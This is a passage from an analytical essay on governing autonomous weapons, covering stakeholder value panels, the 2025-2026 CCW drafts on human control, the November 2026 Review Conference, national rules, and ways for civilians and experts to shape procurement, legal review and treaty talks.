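Verdiesen and Dignum decided against extra sessions with laypeople because these would not provide additional qualitative data. But they also write that non-experts might choose different values and rank them differently, which would be useful additional data. The Rotterdam summit suggests that laypeople can manage the procedure. In *When AI goes to war*, Vallejos, Wortham and Miakinkov describe youth juries in which laypeople deliberated about autonomous weapons specifically. Young people will live longest with whatever rules governments adopt, so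 their lack of technical training is a poor reason to leave them out.

To check the results, Verdiesen sent four other experts a summary of the study and its conclusions. She told them the task would take about seven minutes and asked whether the results were relevant to their work, whether they accepted or disputed them, and how they could use them. Two replied, and both found the results usable. Their replies are mild evidence that practitioners see a purpose in such panels, but they cannot confirm the findings, because neither expert repeated the exercise or heard the discussion.

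The individual interviews for Verdiesen's thesis do not fill this gap, because none of them was meant to find out what the interviewees valued. She spoke with the aerospace researcher and the two drone operators who explained how crews run missions, and she asked a professor at Delft whether her framework was academically relevant.

Participants gained insight into each other's perspectives, but Verdiesen and Dignum do not expect such a discussion to bring supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to a mutual understanding of the arguments for and against them. This is the method's main limit, but they still think it can make a polarised debate more balanced, and they suggest holding online sessions before the Geneva talks.

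That admission is less damaging than it sounds, because people who disagree about banning a weapon may still agree on conditions for using it. In the panels' scenario, an opponent of autonomous weapons and an officer who favours them could both insist that a commander see the drone's evidence before approving an attack. But readers could later mistake the opponent's agreement for consent to the weapon itself. A fair record of a panel would therefore include any remaining objections as well as the group's ranking.

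The panels' values have not yet become rules. Verdiesen and Dignum intended them as the first step of the Glass Box method, which translates values into checkable requirements, but the drone simulation in Verdiesen's thesis used existing military norms instead. The missing steps might start from the policymaker's wish for information that a commander can review. Accountability could be the value, and the norm could be that no commander approves an attack without examining the evidence for it. The drone would then have to send its images along with the error rate of its software in similar conditions, and an evaluator could check afterwards whether the commander had opened them and for how long. Proportionality would be much harder to translate, because a log of what the commander saw cannot establish whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive. Verdiesen leaves such "fuzzier norms"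 to future research.

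## Treaty drafts and national rules on human control

Verdiesen's expert panels included predictability, reliability and explainability among the values relevant to an armed drone. All three were in the draft rules on autonomous weapons that states debated in Geneva in the summer of 2026, but states removed them from the text they adopted in early September. Such drafts are good evidence of which values governments will accept as rules, because a delegation can praise a value in a speech and still refuse a sentence that would oblige its army to act on it. They reflect the views of the most reluctant governments more than those of the average one, because the CCW decides by consensus and any one of its 128 parties can keep a word out.

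### From principles to a draft

CCW states discussed autonomous weapons informally from 2014 and in the Group of Governmental Experts from 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies to the weapons, states should review whether new ones are lawful, and humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use them. The principles make people answerable for a strike but don't specify what those people must know or be able to do, so an army could follow all eleven and still launch a weapon that nobody could recall.

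In 2023 the group reached the more practical conclusion that states should limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, and train its operators, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Later that year CCW states asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging its nature. An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a political declaration, so states could work on the wording before agreeing whether it would bind them.

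Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as states debated it. *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), a list kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, includes versions of 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025. It also includes rival draft articles from eleven states, among them the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. The title of the rival draft describes the proposed prohibitions and other measures as based on humanitarian law, so these states were already trying to keep the rules close to existing obligations.

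The rolling text's main phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", was a compromise. Belgium later reminded the group that it and many other delegations had originally asked for meaningful human control.

Other requirements also changed between versions. The ICRC points out that the May 2025 version restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, and that the July 2026 draft did not. The December 2025 version does not mention predictability, reliability or the traceability of the weapons' use, although Brazil said in September 2026 that every earlier version had required all three. These terms had returned by July 2026, together with explainability.

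### What the December 2025 draft required

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 provides that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that a weapon's use and effects comply with international law. States "should" ensure this by limiting the weapon's targets, duration, area, number of attacks and ability to change its own mission, and by providing a means of timely deactivation or self-destruction. They should also operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, have a human assess the legal obligations with "due regard for ethical considerations", and confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and "military objects".

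A ship's missile-defence gun could meet all of these requirements. The munition that circles over a town and searches for people with rifles would fail the restriction to military objects if "objects" excludes people, but the draft does not explicitly ban attacks on people. Without that restriction, the munition might well meet the other requirements, because it could have a timer and a marked area, and its commander could have considered the law before launching it.

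The draft therefore relies heavily on the term "context-appropriate", which sets no minimum. The draft specifies no maximum area or flight time, and in practice the army using the weapon would judge what the context requires. A self-destruct timer can satisfy the measure on deactivation, so nobody has to be able to stop the weapon early. In Verdiesen's framework, a state could exercise nearly all its control before deployment and very little during it.

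The draft uses "prohibited" for attacks that humanitarian law already forbids, such as attacks on civilians, but only "should" for the measures that would help specify what human control requires.

### Moving the word "human"

In July 2026 the chair turned the rolling text into a draft report. The draft removed the qualifier "context-appropriate" from the main phrase, "human judgement and control", and clarified that the phrase did not necessarily mean constant direct control. In the last week of talks, which began on 31 August, he suggested reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". People could exercise this control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law.

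The reversal separates "human" from "control". The reasons are in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript that is not an official record. Israel argued that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, suggests that a person continuously controls the weapon. In its view, people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, settings and mission planning. Britain said that human mechanisms are only part of how armed forces control what they use, and that the essential thing is for a human to make the judgements the law requires. Australia supported the change because it regards control and judgement as a means of complying with the law, not as a separate duty.

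Pakistan answered that it is always people who set a weapon's area, duration and targets, and that leaving "human" off "control" could suggest a machine might control itself. It also objected to the words "provided they determine", because a commander could satisfy the rule by deciding in good faith before launch that an attack would be lawful, whatever the weapon then did. Norway had a similar worry, because commanders must take constant care to spare civilians, which can require a fresh judgement when circumstances change. In its statement to the session, Human Rights Watch also wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

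Ireland proposed that people must remain able to put their judgement into effect "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore thought this contradicted the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack. Norway replied that the wording did not demand constant control. If the law requires a new judgement at some moment, somebody must be able to apply it to the weapon then.

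Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition at ten o'clock to search for tanks until noon, with good reason to believe that the area is free of civilians. At half past ten, a column of refugees enters it. The judgement made at ten might be enough under the chair's suggestion, but Ireland's wording would require the commander to be able to stop or redirect the munition. Finland's objection applies to the last seconds of a strike, but not to the remaining ninety minutes of searching. Singapore's applies to missile defence, where Norway's reading already removes most of the difficulty. Ireland's proposal therefore seems workable if it is read as Norway read it. Its military disadvantage is that an army could no longer send such a weapon on a long search without a dependable link.

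The American delegation proposed a compromise that called for measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible". If the enemy jams the link, cancelling may not be feasible, so the commander in the example might have no duty to do it. But the United States considered three things always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected harm to civilians, and measures to limit that harm. It also objected that the draft required only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects, when the law requires them to actually limit those effects.

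China, by contrast, preferred the original phrase and called human control the core of the provision, but it wanted to remove the limits on duration and area from the list of measures and keep only the limit on types of target. Support for the words "human control" therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much control a government would accept in practice.

States adopted the reversed phrase. Italy described the result as human judgement and control, exercised directly or indirectly. Shortly before adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. The wording thus commits states to a human role, but it does not settle how close to the strike a person must make the judgement, or whether anyone must be able to stop the weapon once it is searching for targets.

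### What the adopted report left out

Delegates finished the report in the early hours of 5 September, but it is dated 4 September because the chair stopped the clock that evening. Human Rights Watch reported that the final version no longer mentioned ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or design and development. The earlier drafts and delegations' remarks a week later, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, mostly support this account.

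| Matter | December 2025 draft | Drafts of July to early September 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control", then the reverse | "Control and human judgment", direct or indirect |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Included | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Words absent | Included | Removed |
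| Weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Use prohibited | Weaker, according to Brazil |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Included until 3 September | Removed |
| Weapons that change their own mission parameters | Human intervention for significant changes | Human authorisation for substantial changes | Missing, according to France |
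| Applicable law | International law, especially humanitarian law | The same, then international law applicable in armed conflict | International law applicable in armed conflict |

The final text seems to cover more than international humanitarian law, contrary to what Human Rights Watch wrote. The chair and Brazil both described it as requiring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a formula the United States had proposed during the last week. Norway understood the formula to include human rights law wherever that law applies in war. It leaves out policing in peacetime, which the ICRC fears as another use for weapons that target people.

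The dispute over predictability and related terms was partly technical. In the United Nations transcript of the debate, Britain said that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning. It was particularly concerned that diplomats might take "traceable" to mean that a weapon can be traced to an accountable person, whereas engineers use the word for reconstructing the data and logic behind a system's output. Britain regarded the engineers' meaning as close to explainability and would have kept the word "explainable". Australia, France, Japan and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", since no weapon is perfectly predictable.

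These were reasons to improve the sentence rather than delete it. On 3 September the chair's revised draft still contained the disputed paragraph. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he said that some delegations did not see its terms as agreed legal concepts but that it mattered greatly to many others, so he had added an explanation of what the terms required. The draft therefore lost these words in the last day and a half of the talks. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, and Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Much of the bargaining took place in informal evening meetings, so the public record does not show who demanded each deletion.

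Delegations gave clearer reasons for limiting the reference to ethics. The United Arab Emirates was flexible about keeping it but wanted a clear line between ethics and law, so that nobody could later present an ethical consideration as a legal commitment. Israel found it confusing to combine legal and ethical assessment with the chain of command in one clause. Separating ethics from law is sensible drafting, but states could have done so by giving ethics its own sentence. Panama and Cuba regretted that the final text had no sentence on ethics.

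The chair also removed the paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language. Changing it to "should" might have implied that existing duties were optional, which may have damaged the law more than deleting the paragraph did. The chair therefore left the matter to later negotiations.

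Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security argued that other parts of the draft preserved most of the requirements behind the deleted words. A commander who must anticipate a weapon's effects needs a predictable weapon, testing supports reliability, and a duty to make capabilities understandable supports explainability. Only traceability had little support in other paragraphs, so they proposed that states keep operational logs that would let investigators reconstruct what a weapon did.

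That argument was stronger for the draft than it is for the adopted report. Brazil said the final version fell short of recognising the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, which was the strongest basis for predictability. France said the technical side of testing, legal reviews of modified weapons, and ways to put accountability into practice also still needed work. The adopted report does contain measures on responsibility, accountability and risk reduction. States were thus willing to include accountability and the safety of civilians as long as the wording stayed close to existing law, but were less willing to include technical standards that an engineer could test or moral considerations that go beyond the law.

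### Which weapons the report covers

Before the group adopted the definition, the chair read out his understanding of it. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he said that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, not on what its designers intended it for. A manufacturer could not exclude a weapon from the definition by calling its autonomous mode a secondary function.

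He also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the weapon decides which objects in it to attack, the definition covers the weapon. This implies that a weapon sent against a specific group may fall outside the definition.

Tan's swarm of drones may not count as autonomous under this definition when it is launched at a particular formation of tanks. Once the tanks scatter and the drones attack anything that looks like an enemy tank, their target is a category, and the definition should cover them. But an army could insist that its drones were still pursuing the original group, and the chair's explanation doesn't settle how well the drones must be able to tell those tanks from others.

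### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse its text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. By then, many states wanted to start negotiating. By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 by August 2026, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 after the September session. Seventy of those 76 were CCW parties. They made up about 55% of all parties, which is a majority, but the CCW decides by consensus.

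Support was broader in the UN General Assembly, which adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. In the month before the conference, the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another. A News reported that, according to the ICRC, 163 states used it to call for negotiating an instrument. The Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority, so the same few objectors could not stop it. But its resolutions do not oblige anyone to negotiate, and a government can vote for "an instrument" while hoping it will not be binding.

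At the conference, held from 16 to 21 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster summarising *The Guardian*, reports that Russia led the opposition and used delaying tactics from the first day. Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia was not acting in good faith, but that the United States was looking for a text everyone could accept. The United States was still reluctant to commit to a treaty and suggested allowing five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said that 15 months would be enough.

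Press lists of states that opposed a binding treaty need some care. Antena 3 names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as opponents, but it also reports that European and NATO countries supported a new protocol or were open to one. In September, Türkiye clearly rejected any step towards a binding instrument. France said that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, though it was willing to consider other mandates, and Germany asked for further work on "a meaningful instrument". France and Germany then looked more like states seeking a compromise than firm opponents, though their positions may have hardened by November.

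After a final night of talks, states gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the CCW. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called the outcome a significant achievement, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said states had merely agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

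The new mandate is somewhat better than Tegmark suggests. The group previously had to list elements for a possible instrument, whereas it now has to produce the instrument and address its legal status. But any party can still block the result, and the group could spend the two years on subjects it has already discussed. In September Panama proposed cutting meetings to five days if the group was only going to repeat itself. The United States wanted several years, more sessions and subgroups on particular legal and technical problems.

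The conference excluded several states that are not CCW members from the negotiations, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the president in protest. Nakamitsu was disappointed that procedural disagreements had also kept the conference from reviewing how well states were implementing the convention, at a time when conflicts and civilian casualties were increasing.

### National rules

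The American policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which depend on circumstances, as does the human role in the first Geneva phrase. Unlike that phrase, the directive's wording mentions judgment but not control. The January 2023 version also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. These reviews can stop a bad weapon early, which a Geneva report cannot do by itself.

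A government can also change its own directive much faster than states can change a treaty, and President Trump set out to change the American directive in June 2026. In Geneva, the United States was in some ways more specific than "appropriate levels", describing an assessment of expected civilian harm as always necessary. Writing that requirement into the directive would be a simple way for the United States to show that it is serious, and would require nobody else's consent.

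Other military powers also endorse a human role but want to define it themselves. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that human control helps ensure compliance with humanitarian law, and that each state should choose the forms and methods. China argued during the drafting that no uniform standard was possible because states understand responsibility differently and treat their legal obligations as internal affairs. Under such policies, two armies could both claim to exercise human control even if one approved every strike and the other set limits before launch and did not supervise the weapon afterward.

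National practice can nonetheless be better than a country's treaty commitments suggest. Ukraine noted that some states outside the 1977 protocol that requires legal reviews of new weapons have effective review procedures, while some states bound by it have none. India proposed using the expert group to compare how governments apply the agreed elements. That would help outsiders judge national practice, provided governments described actual weapons and decisions rather than general policy.

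### Binding rules or existing law

States in the talks agree that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but not on whether it is specific enough.

Israel considers existing international humanitarian law sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. General duties cover weapons not yet invented, whereas a detailed rule may be a poor fit for the next generation of weapons. Russia sees no convincing case for new prohibitions and expects autonomous weapons to bring humanitarian benefits. India worries that rules could stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research. Singapore shares the aspiration for binding rules but argued that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons did not join.

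Supporters of a treaty think general duties leave too much to each government. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. New Zealand wants common obligations that will last. The ICRC argues that a treaty must add prohibitions and restrictions to existing law, not merely restate it.

Adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would change how the law treats the munition that targets people carrying rifles. Under existing law, its commander must expect every strike to be lawful. The commander could claim in good faith that everyone carrying a rifle in that district was a fighter, and a court would have to decide after the deaths, largely from the army's own evidence, whether that belief was reasonable. Under the ban, launching the munition would be unlawful whatever the commander expected. The ban would also prevent some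 attacks that might have been lawful, such as one on a remote position with no civilians nearby. How much that matters depends on how often an army could rule out both civilians and attempts to surrender for the whole flight. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine an army doing so in realistic combat.

The drafting history counts against the claim that existing law is already clear. If it were, states should have been able to restate it easily, but they argued about whether a judgement made before launch is enough and weakened a provision on effects that users cannot anticipate. Unclear law does not explain all of this, because states belong to different treaties and do not want to endorse obligations they never accepted. Türkiye, which has not joined the 1977 protocol, declared that even the word "must" in the report applies to each state only as far as its existing obligations go. This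 is a reasonable legal position, but it means that the report puts no new duty on a government that already considers its practice lawful.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, where Russia would have no veto, as states did for cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa, which favours negotiations, warned in September that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen the divisions between states. A treaty without the main military powers would do little to prevent accidental escalation between them, since that requires limits on both sides. But a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still protect anyone whom its members' armies might otherwise have attacked with such weapons, even if Russia and the United States never signed it.

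## Ways for stakeholder deliberation to enter the rules

The expert group in Geneva has until late 2028 to produce an instrument on autonomous weapons, and any of the 128 parties can block it. Other rules take effect much sooner. Before anyone launches a weapon, a ministry writes its specification, signs a contract for it, asks lawyers to review it and tells crews when they may use it. Soldiers, engineers or civilians who have discussed the values at stake could influence any of these decisions, but many rarely get the chance.

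| Point of entry | Who takes part | Who is usually absent | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and procurement | Officials, engineers, suppliers, some future users | Critics of the weapon; people who live where it will operate | Defence ministry |
| Supplier's contract | Company managers and the ministry's buyers | Soldiers, legislators, civilians | The company can refuse; the ministry can buy elsewhere |
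| Legal review | Government lawyers and technical advisers | Legislators, outside scientists, the public | Defence ministry |
| Rules of engagement | Commanders, legal advisers, sometimes ministers | Civilians in the area of operations | Military and political leaders |
| Parliamentary inquiry | Legislators, witnesses, anyone who sends in evidence | Most foreign civilians | The committee recommends; the government decides |
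| REAIM summits | Governments, companies, academics, campaigners | Countries that stay away | Each government, on whether to endorse a non-binding text |
| General Assembly | 193 member states, with observers | Armed groups; most affected civilians | Member states, by vote |
| CCW talks | 128 parties, and observers when admitted | Observers, during closed sessions | The parties, by consensus |

### Design, purchase and legal review

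A weapon costs least to change while its requirements are still being written. Boshuijzen-van Burken has written a primer on using value sensitive design when armed forces design and buy autonomous systems. If a stakeholder panel wanted commanders to see the evidence before approving an attack, the defence ministry could write that into the contract without other governments' agreement, and refuse delivery of any drone that failed to provide the evidence in trials.

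But the ministry also chooses whom to consult, and it can waive a requirement that proves expensive. Even the ministry's own principles can fail to make it into the contract, as some officials in the Government Accountability Office's Pentagon survey reported.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to review any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Few countries have a formal procedure for these reviews, and those that do usually keep the results confidential. The reviewers can have real power, since a ministry would have difficulty buying a weapon that its own lawyers had judged unlawful.

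Whether a weapon is lawful is separate from whether people find it acceptable. A panel's view that machines should not kill would count only with a reviewer who accepts a broader reading of the Martens Clause, under which public conscience matters in law. A panel could more easily contribute facts. A reviewer assessing a munition that searches for people with rifles needs to know who carries rifles where the army expects to fight. If farmers and wedding guests do, the weapon will mistake them for fighters. Villagers probably know these customs better than the manufacturer does, and an army could ask refugees or aid workers about them without disclosing anything about the weapon.

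Verdiesen suggests that national review committees could also follow up on the findings of post-mission reviews. This would help lessons from one deployment reach the next, which they often fail to do, and would give the committees evidence of how the weapons behaved around real people.

Rules of engagement are quicker to change than a weapon's design because commanders can revise them during an operation. Armed forces keep many of these rules secret, since an enemy could exploit knowing when soldiers must hold their fire. A civilian panel therefore could not expect to read the actual rules, but it could consider a question of principle, such as whether an autonomous munition may search an inhabited town at all, and leave commanders to set the area and time limits. However, the panel might never find out whether commanders followed its advice.

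### Limits that a supplier sets

In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, tried to set limits by contract, refusing to let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court, and its competitor OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

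A supplier may know better than the buyer how its software fails, and it can prohibit a use without waiting for a treaty. But Anthropic's managers set this limit without consulting a panel of soldiers or civilians from war zones. A company can also drop a limit later, and it may be unable to check how an army uses its models on classified networks.

Defence officials can reasonably object that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight wars. But a company need not sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, since the government can buy from another supplier. For the same reason, a company's limit protects people only if every capable supplier insists on it. A law setting the same limit would bind all suppliers and come from elected representatives.

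### The House of Lords inquiry

The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, also submitted evidence, so the inquiry gave critics access to the process, which a legal review rarely does.

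In its report that December, the committee wanted meaningful human control at every stage of a weapon's life, a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, and a definition of autonomous weapons that did not depend on any particular technology, according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*. It also asked the government to seek "democratic endorsement" of autonomous weapons and to give Parliament a larger role in decisions about them, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. The defence ministry had said it welcomed transparency and challenge, but the committee had not yet found that it did.

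The UK government replied two months later in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It pointed to its existing commitment to meaningful human control. It declined to adopt an official definition, partly because others might treat one as the starting point for a treaty against some of these weapons. The inquiry made ministers explain their position in public, which is a form of accountability, but it did not persuade them to accept a definition that might later have restricted them.

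The committee was also less diverse than its list of witnesses. Drone Wars UK complained in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) that the members all came from the core of the country's political and security establishment. The members' background makes their criticism of the ministry harder to dismiss, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the public had endorsed anything.

When the Lords debated the report in April 2024, Holmes cited a more encouraging precedent (*Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*), the public inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired from 1982 to 1984. Its members disagreed about the moral status of embryos, but a majority recommended that researchers keep none alive for more than 14 days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. Warnock's committee had an easier task in some ways, since the state could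 license and inspect the clinics, and a British limit gave no enemy a military advantage. Still, the inquiry shows that people who disagree deeply about values can produce a rule that inspectors can check.

### Summits and the General Assembly

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in 2024. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that REAIM calls itself a platform for all stakeholders but cannot make law. Before the second summit, the organisers held regional consultations in cities including Singapore, Nairobi and Santiago, which let governments outside the main military powers comment earlier. Each government then chose whether to endorse the result. The United States and China did not endorse the declaration from the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026.

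The UN General Assembly includes many countries that have not joined the CCW. In 2023 it asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons, and in 2024 it asked for consultations, which were held in New York in May 2025. Because these were informal, governments and observers could exchange views but not adopt rules. SIPRI reports that many stakeholders want a forum that gives more attention to human rights, unintended escalation and strategic stability than the Geneva group does. The Assembly can discuss all these issues, including how police might use these weapons in peacetime.

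SIPRI also warns that a wider debate has drawbacks. More participants usually need more time and start with different levels of knowledge, parallel talks may produce incompatible results, and the major military powers may feel less committed to the outcome. The Assembly's vote in October 2026 supports that last concern. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution calling for negotiations, and nine states, including China, abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The Assembly is therefore a good place to find out what most governments want, but it has less influence over some of the armies most likely to use the weapons.

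### Who may speak in Geneva

Observers at CCW meetings, such as the European Union and campaign groups, have no vote. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) explains that they may speak by long-standing practice. However, SIPRI notes that some states have tried over the years to keep civil society out of certain sessions. Four days before the Review Conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked states to let civil society participate throughout.

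On the first morning, Russia objected to any participation by observers, and the conference could not adopt its agenda. The president moved the talks into informal meetings, and they stayed behind closed doors for much of the week, according to *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, an AFP report carried by Head Topics. On the last night, 15 delegates bargained on a staircase. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

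Admitting observers would have given delegates access to independent experts and given the public a better record of which government asked for which change, though Russia would still have had its veto. Without that record, citizens cannot easily hold their delegation to account for its concessions. Negotiators often make concessions in private that they would refuse in public, so states could keep some meetings private and still publish each new draft with the names of those who proposed the changes.

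### Panels before the Geneva sessions

Verdiesen and Dignum suggest holding online value deliberations before the Geneva sessions. The timing makes sense because most delegates arrive with instructions from their capitals. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Discussion in Geneva could hardly have changed that. Earlier deliberations could involve the officials who write the instructions, and holding them online would help countries that cannot afford to send many people to Geneva.

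Participants could rank wordings that states have proposed, such as the rival versions of the clause on human control from September 2026, instead of an imaginary drone's settings. If they tested each version on refugees entering a munition's search area and on a missile approaching a ship, they might agree on one rule for missile defence and a stricter one for long searches.

This would work best where governments misunderstand each other or have different weapons in mind, and would do little where a government understands the rule but does not want to be bound by it. Still, a few online sessions take little effort compared with two more years of talks, so they would be worth holding even if they resolved only a few disputes.

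The panels should include engineers, soldiers who operate similar weapons, and people who have lived under armed drones, because a panel of officials alone would repeat the membership of the Geneva talks. Delegations would also need to receive the panels' results well before their governments settled on a position.

### The case for a democratic offset

Thumfart (2023) makes a broader case for opening up military AI in *The democratic offset*. The title refers to the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy of 2014 to 2018, which tried to counter the rise of China and Russia with a technological lead in AI and uncrewed systems. Thumfart worries that authoritarian states have an advantage because they can collect their citizens' data without restriction, and that AI also helps them control those citizens. He argues that democracies can offset this advantage through contestation, deliberation and participation,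 which authoritarian states tend to suppress.

Thumfart's argument about human control begins with the duty to disobey. Under customary humanitarian law, soldiers who carry out an unlawful order are criminally responsible if they knew it was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly unlawful. A person supervising a weapon can therefore protect civilians only if they can refuse. Thumfart thinks people learn to refuse in societies where they are free to argue with authority, so he considers human control worth less in an army that punishes dissent.

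This is a useful correction to models that include a human in the loop but leave out what happens if that person refuses. Thumfart's example of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is awkward, though, because Petrov was serving a dictatorship when he disbelieved a satellite warning of an American missile attack in 1983 and may have prevented a nuclear war. Democratic armies also have strict hierarchies, as Thumfart acknowledges, so whether a drone operator can safely refuse an order may depend as much on the unit as on the country.

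Thumfart also proposes designing the technology to allow for disagreement. He adopts a proposal by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt that developers should model the same event or person in at least one alternative way. If one model classified an object as a rifle and another classified it as a spade, the operator would have a reason to look again. He would have the software keep thorough records for auditors, and he supports Grimal and Pollard's idea that the software could warn an operator that an order was probably illegal, or refuse to carry it out. Soldiers would have to be able to overrule the software, and civilian stakeholders would have to be able to challenge both the soldiers and the software.

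A ministry could write most of this into a procurement contract. But alternative models are useful only if they fail in different ways, and two systems trained on similar images may make the same mistake. Software that can refuse orders also needs a safeguard against refusing lawful ones, such as an order to stop an attack.

Thumfart's claim that openness would give democracies a military advantage is less convincing. He argues that "cognitive diversity", a variety of ways of thinking, makes armies and their software more adaptable, though he calls his claims philosophical speculations that researchers still need to test. He cites a remark by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, that OpenAI's dialogue-based approach would have been impossible in China, but Chinese companies have since released capable chatbots.

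Thumfart also points to Ukrainian civilians who gathered intelligence and flew drones, but helping to fight a war is different from helping to write its rules. Civilians who locate targets for an army may lose their protection from attack while they do so, and Thumfart admits that such participation is hard to reconcile with the principle of distinction. His proposals for contesting military software are easier to defend than those for involving civilians in combat.

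### Secrecy, expertise and speed

Armed forces cannot discuss a sensor's weaknesses in public without helping the enemy. Thumfart accepts this and asks only that deliberation be as open as security allows. Verdiesen and Dignum's panels avoided the problem by using an invented scenario. Such a scenario is enough to decide whether a weapon should ever select people as targets, because the answer does not usually depend on a classified range or frequency. Judging whether a particular weapon is reliable requires its actual test results, which a small group with security clearance could examine before publishing its conclusion without the details.

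Laypeople may misunderstand the technology, as some of the specialists did when they disagreed about what "99% confidence" meant. The usual solution is to have experts give evidence and answer questions while others weigh the values, much as a jury listens to a forensic scientist. It matters who chooses the experts, because a panel that heard only from the manufacturer could learn a lot about the weapon's successes but nothing about its failures.

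Stakeholder deliberation has not been what slowed the rules, though some people think there is no time for it. Viscount Waverley told the Lords that proceeding with caution "is for an ideal world", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). He wanted to move on from the abstract and procedural because war was on the horizon. But the Lords committee needed less than a year, and the specialists' panels met for only one session each. States have been talking in Geneva since 2014 and missed the Secretary-General's target of concluding a treaty by the end of 2026, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. Panels should consider principles that will still apply after a weapon's software is updated, because an opinion about one version could be out of date before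 anyone acted on it.

### Adversaries, selection and the veto

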